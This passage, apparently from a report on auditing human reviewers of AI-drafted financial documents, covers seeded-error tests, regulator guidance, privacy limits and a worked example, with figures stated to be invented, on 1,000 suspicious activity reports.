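A firm can set a threshold for time per item by working out how long the document takes to read. At 250 words a minute, an eight-page letter of 3,000 words takes 12 minutes. If an adviser approves it after two minutes, there needs to be an explanation, such as the adviser having read a printed copy.

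Approval patterns are the weakest evidence. The Financial Stability Board advises firms to investigate constant approval, but Ben missed nearly twice as many errors as Ana with the same override rate. Comparisons are fairer if the bank assigns cases at random, since an officer who receives the simplest cases should approve more of them. Even then, an unusual pattern is best used to choose whose work to send for repeat review.

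### Tests that regulators recommend or run

Two data protection regulators suggest planting errors. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, describes recurring "mystery-shopping actions" in which an organisation introduces misleading data or outputs and checks whether its reviewers detect them. It also suggests regularly giving reviewers a case to decide without the algorithm, which could reveal whether they still have the skill to disagree with it. The final guidance came out in July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. In Britain, the ICO's *Human review* lists mystery shopping as an option for firms.

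The FCA already runs tests with false data, but these test firms' software rather than their reviewers. According to UK Finance, the banking trade body, firms load a synthetic data set into the systems that screen customers and payments for sanctioned people. According to the FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), 90% of the alerts in its tests identified the right person or organisation when the name matched exactly, and 75% did when the name varied slightly.

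Even when screening software works well, the people who handle its alerts can miss problems. The FCA describes a bank whose analysts, under pressure to meet internal targets, skipped a mandatory escalation step and missed a connection to a sanctioned shipowner. A test of the software alone would not have found the skipped step. The FCA lists periodic testing of alert investigations as good practice but does not say how many firms do it or what they find.

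The FCA (2026) has worked on a synthetic data set with embedded patterns of money laundering, to help firms test new detection methods. Data like this could make it easier for a bank to build complete test cases for its reviewers, although the project team found it hard to balance realism with privacy.

British regulators have also tested advisers. In 2013 the FCA's predecessor reported on 231 visits by mystery shoppers to six banks and building societies. Advisers gave unsuitable advice in 11% of the visits and gathered too little information in another 15%. The exercise tested advice rather than checking, but it shows that a supervisor can test staff as they work. No bank or advice firm seems to have published how often its reviewers catch errors planted in its own AI drafts.

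### Objections to testing reviewers

If a false draft escapes the test, a client might act on a bad pension recommendation, or a false entry might end up in the accounts. The main protection is a marker on each test item that reviewers can't see but the sending system can read, so that the system blocks the item's release. Accounting tests should run on a copy of the ledger, and someone should account for every test item at the end of each day. A reviewer might also act before signing, for example by phoning the client, so someone who knows about the tests must be available to step in. If the firm can't put these safeguards in place, it should rely on repeat review.

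Forensic laboratories have had a similar problem keeping tests both secret and under control. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* explains that in Houston, case managers stand between the people who request forensic tests and the analysts, and it considers this arrangement a precondition for blind testing. A bank's equivalent might be a small team that assigns cases but doesn't review them.

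Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) found that about one projected image in six at airports looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. The effect on the results was small: they estimated that without the badly aligned images, the miss rate would have risen from 11.7% to 12.8%. Analysts at the Houston laboratory recognised only 51 of the 901 blind samples completed between 2015 and 2018 as tests. A firm can ask reviewers to report suspected tests, analyse those separately and retire each seeded error after a few uses.

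Targets are harder to deal with, because if a bonus depends on catching seeded errors, reviewers will look for the kinds of error the firm plants and may reject sound drafts to be safe. Scoring false alarms as well removes part of the incentive. Buser and colleagues warn that immediate feedback is also risky, since baggage screeners who hear that a suspicious item is not a test may wrongly assume the bag is safe. A compliance officer who flags a gap in a report should therefore finish investigating it before learning whether it was planted. The firm also has to weigh these distortions against existing ones, since the analysts who skipped the sanctions check were already working to a target that rewarded speed.

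Logs and test scores are employees' personal data, so in Britain and the EU the firm needs a lawful reason to collect them and has to tell staff about the monitoring. In Germany, a works council generally has a say over technology that can monitor employees' performance. The Dutch Data Protection Authority says that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm.

A firm can tell reviewers about the testing programme while keeping individual tests secret. The airport's screeners knew that their employer was testing them. The firm can also limit who sees named results and how long it keeps them, and respond to a poor score by offering training. Disciplining someone over a dozen seeded errors would be unfair as well as unpopular, because it took many images to measure one screener reliably.

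### A quarter's evidence on 1,000 reports

Suppose a bank's five compliance officers each approve and file 200 AI-drafted suspicious activity reports between July and September, 1,000 in total. The bank adds 120 complete test cases, adapted from old files, to their queues, 60 with one material error each and 60 with none. Second reviewers also repeat the work on 150 randomly chosen filed reports. The figures below are invented.

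| Evidence | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors found | 42 of 60 (70%) | 57% to 80% |
| Wrong figures | 19 of 20 (95%) | 76% to 99% |
| Right figure, wrong account | 14 of 20 (70%) | 48% to 85% |
| Omissions | 9 of 20 (45%) | 26% to 66% |
| Sound test drafts wrongly changed | 3 of 60 (5%) | 2% to 14% |
| Filed reports with a material error, on repeat review | 6 of 150 (4%) | 2% to 8% |
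| Filed reports that the bank later amended | 3 of 1,000 | Full count |
| Approved without opening the list of the owner's other accounts | 380 of 1,000 | Full count |
| Approved in under a minute | 40 of 1,000 | Full count |
| Drafts that officers changed | 100 of 1,000 | Full count |

The second reviewers caught 80% of the errors that the bank planted in their sample, so the estimated share of faulty reports rises from 4% to 5%, or about 50 of the 1,000. The number could be anywhere from 23 to 106, allowing for chance in the sample of 150. The bank has had to amend only three reports, so it would probably miss most of the faulty ones if it waited for errors to surface.

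The bank also examined the 100 drafts that officers changed and found that 50 of the changes corrected a material error. If officers caught 50 real errors and missed another 50, they detected about 50% of real errors, compared with 70% of seeded ones. Chance could explain the gap. But five of the six errors that the second reviewers found were omissions, whereas only a third of the seeded errors were, so the test was probably too easy. The bank should plant more omissions next quarter.

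Officers may miss omissions because they don't check the owner's other accounts. According to the logs, the officer had not opened the list of those accounts in nine of the 11 cases where a seeded omission was missed. The bank could have the AI system attach the list to every draft and then test whether officers catch more omissions.

Each officer saw 12 seeded errors and caught between six and ten of them. The confidence intervals for the best and worst scores overlap widely, so the bank has no basis for ranking its officers. It should ask about the 40 approvals that took less than a minute, which is too little time to read the narrative. Unless the officers had read those reports elsewhere, they approved them without reading the narratives.

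The compliance chief could then sign a statement like this:

> From July to September, our officers found about 70% of the errors we planted, but fewer than half of the omissions. We estimate that about 5% of the 1,000 reports we filed still contained a material error or omission, though the true figure could be as low as 2% or as high as 11%. In 380 cases, the officer did not open the list of the owner's other accounts. We are investigating 40 approvals that were too quick to be real reviews. We did not test alerts that the software closed by itself or cases that officers decided not to report.

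On this evidence, the firm can claim that review removed roughly half of the material errors in the drafts, but not that officers verified every report, even though all 1,000 have an officer's name on them.
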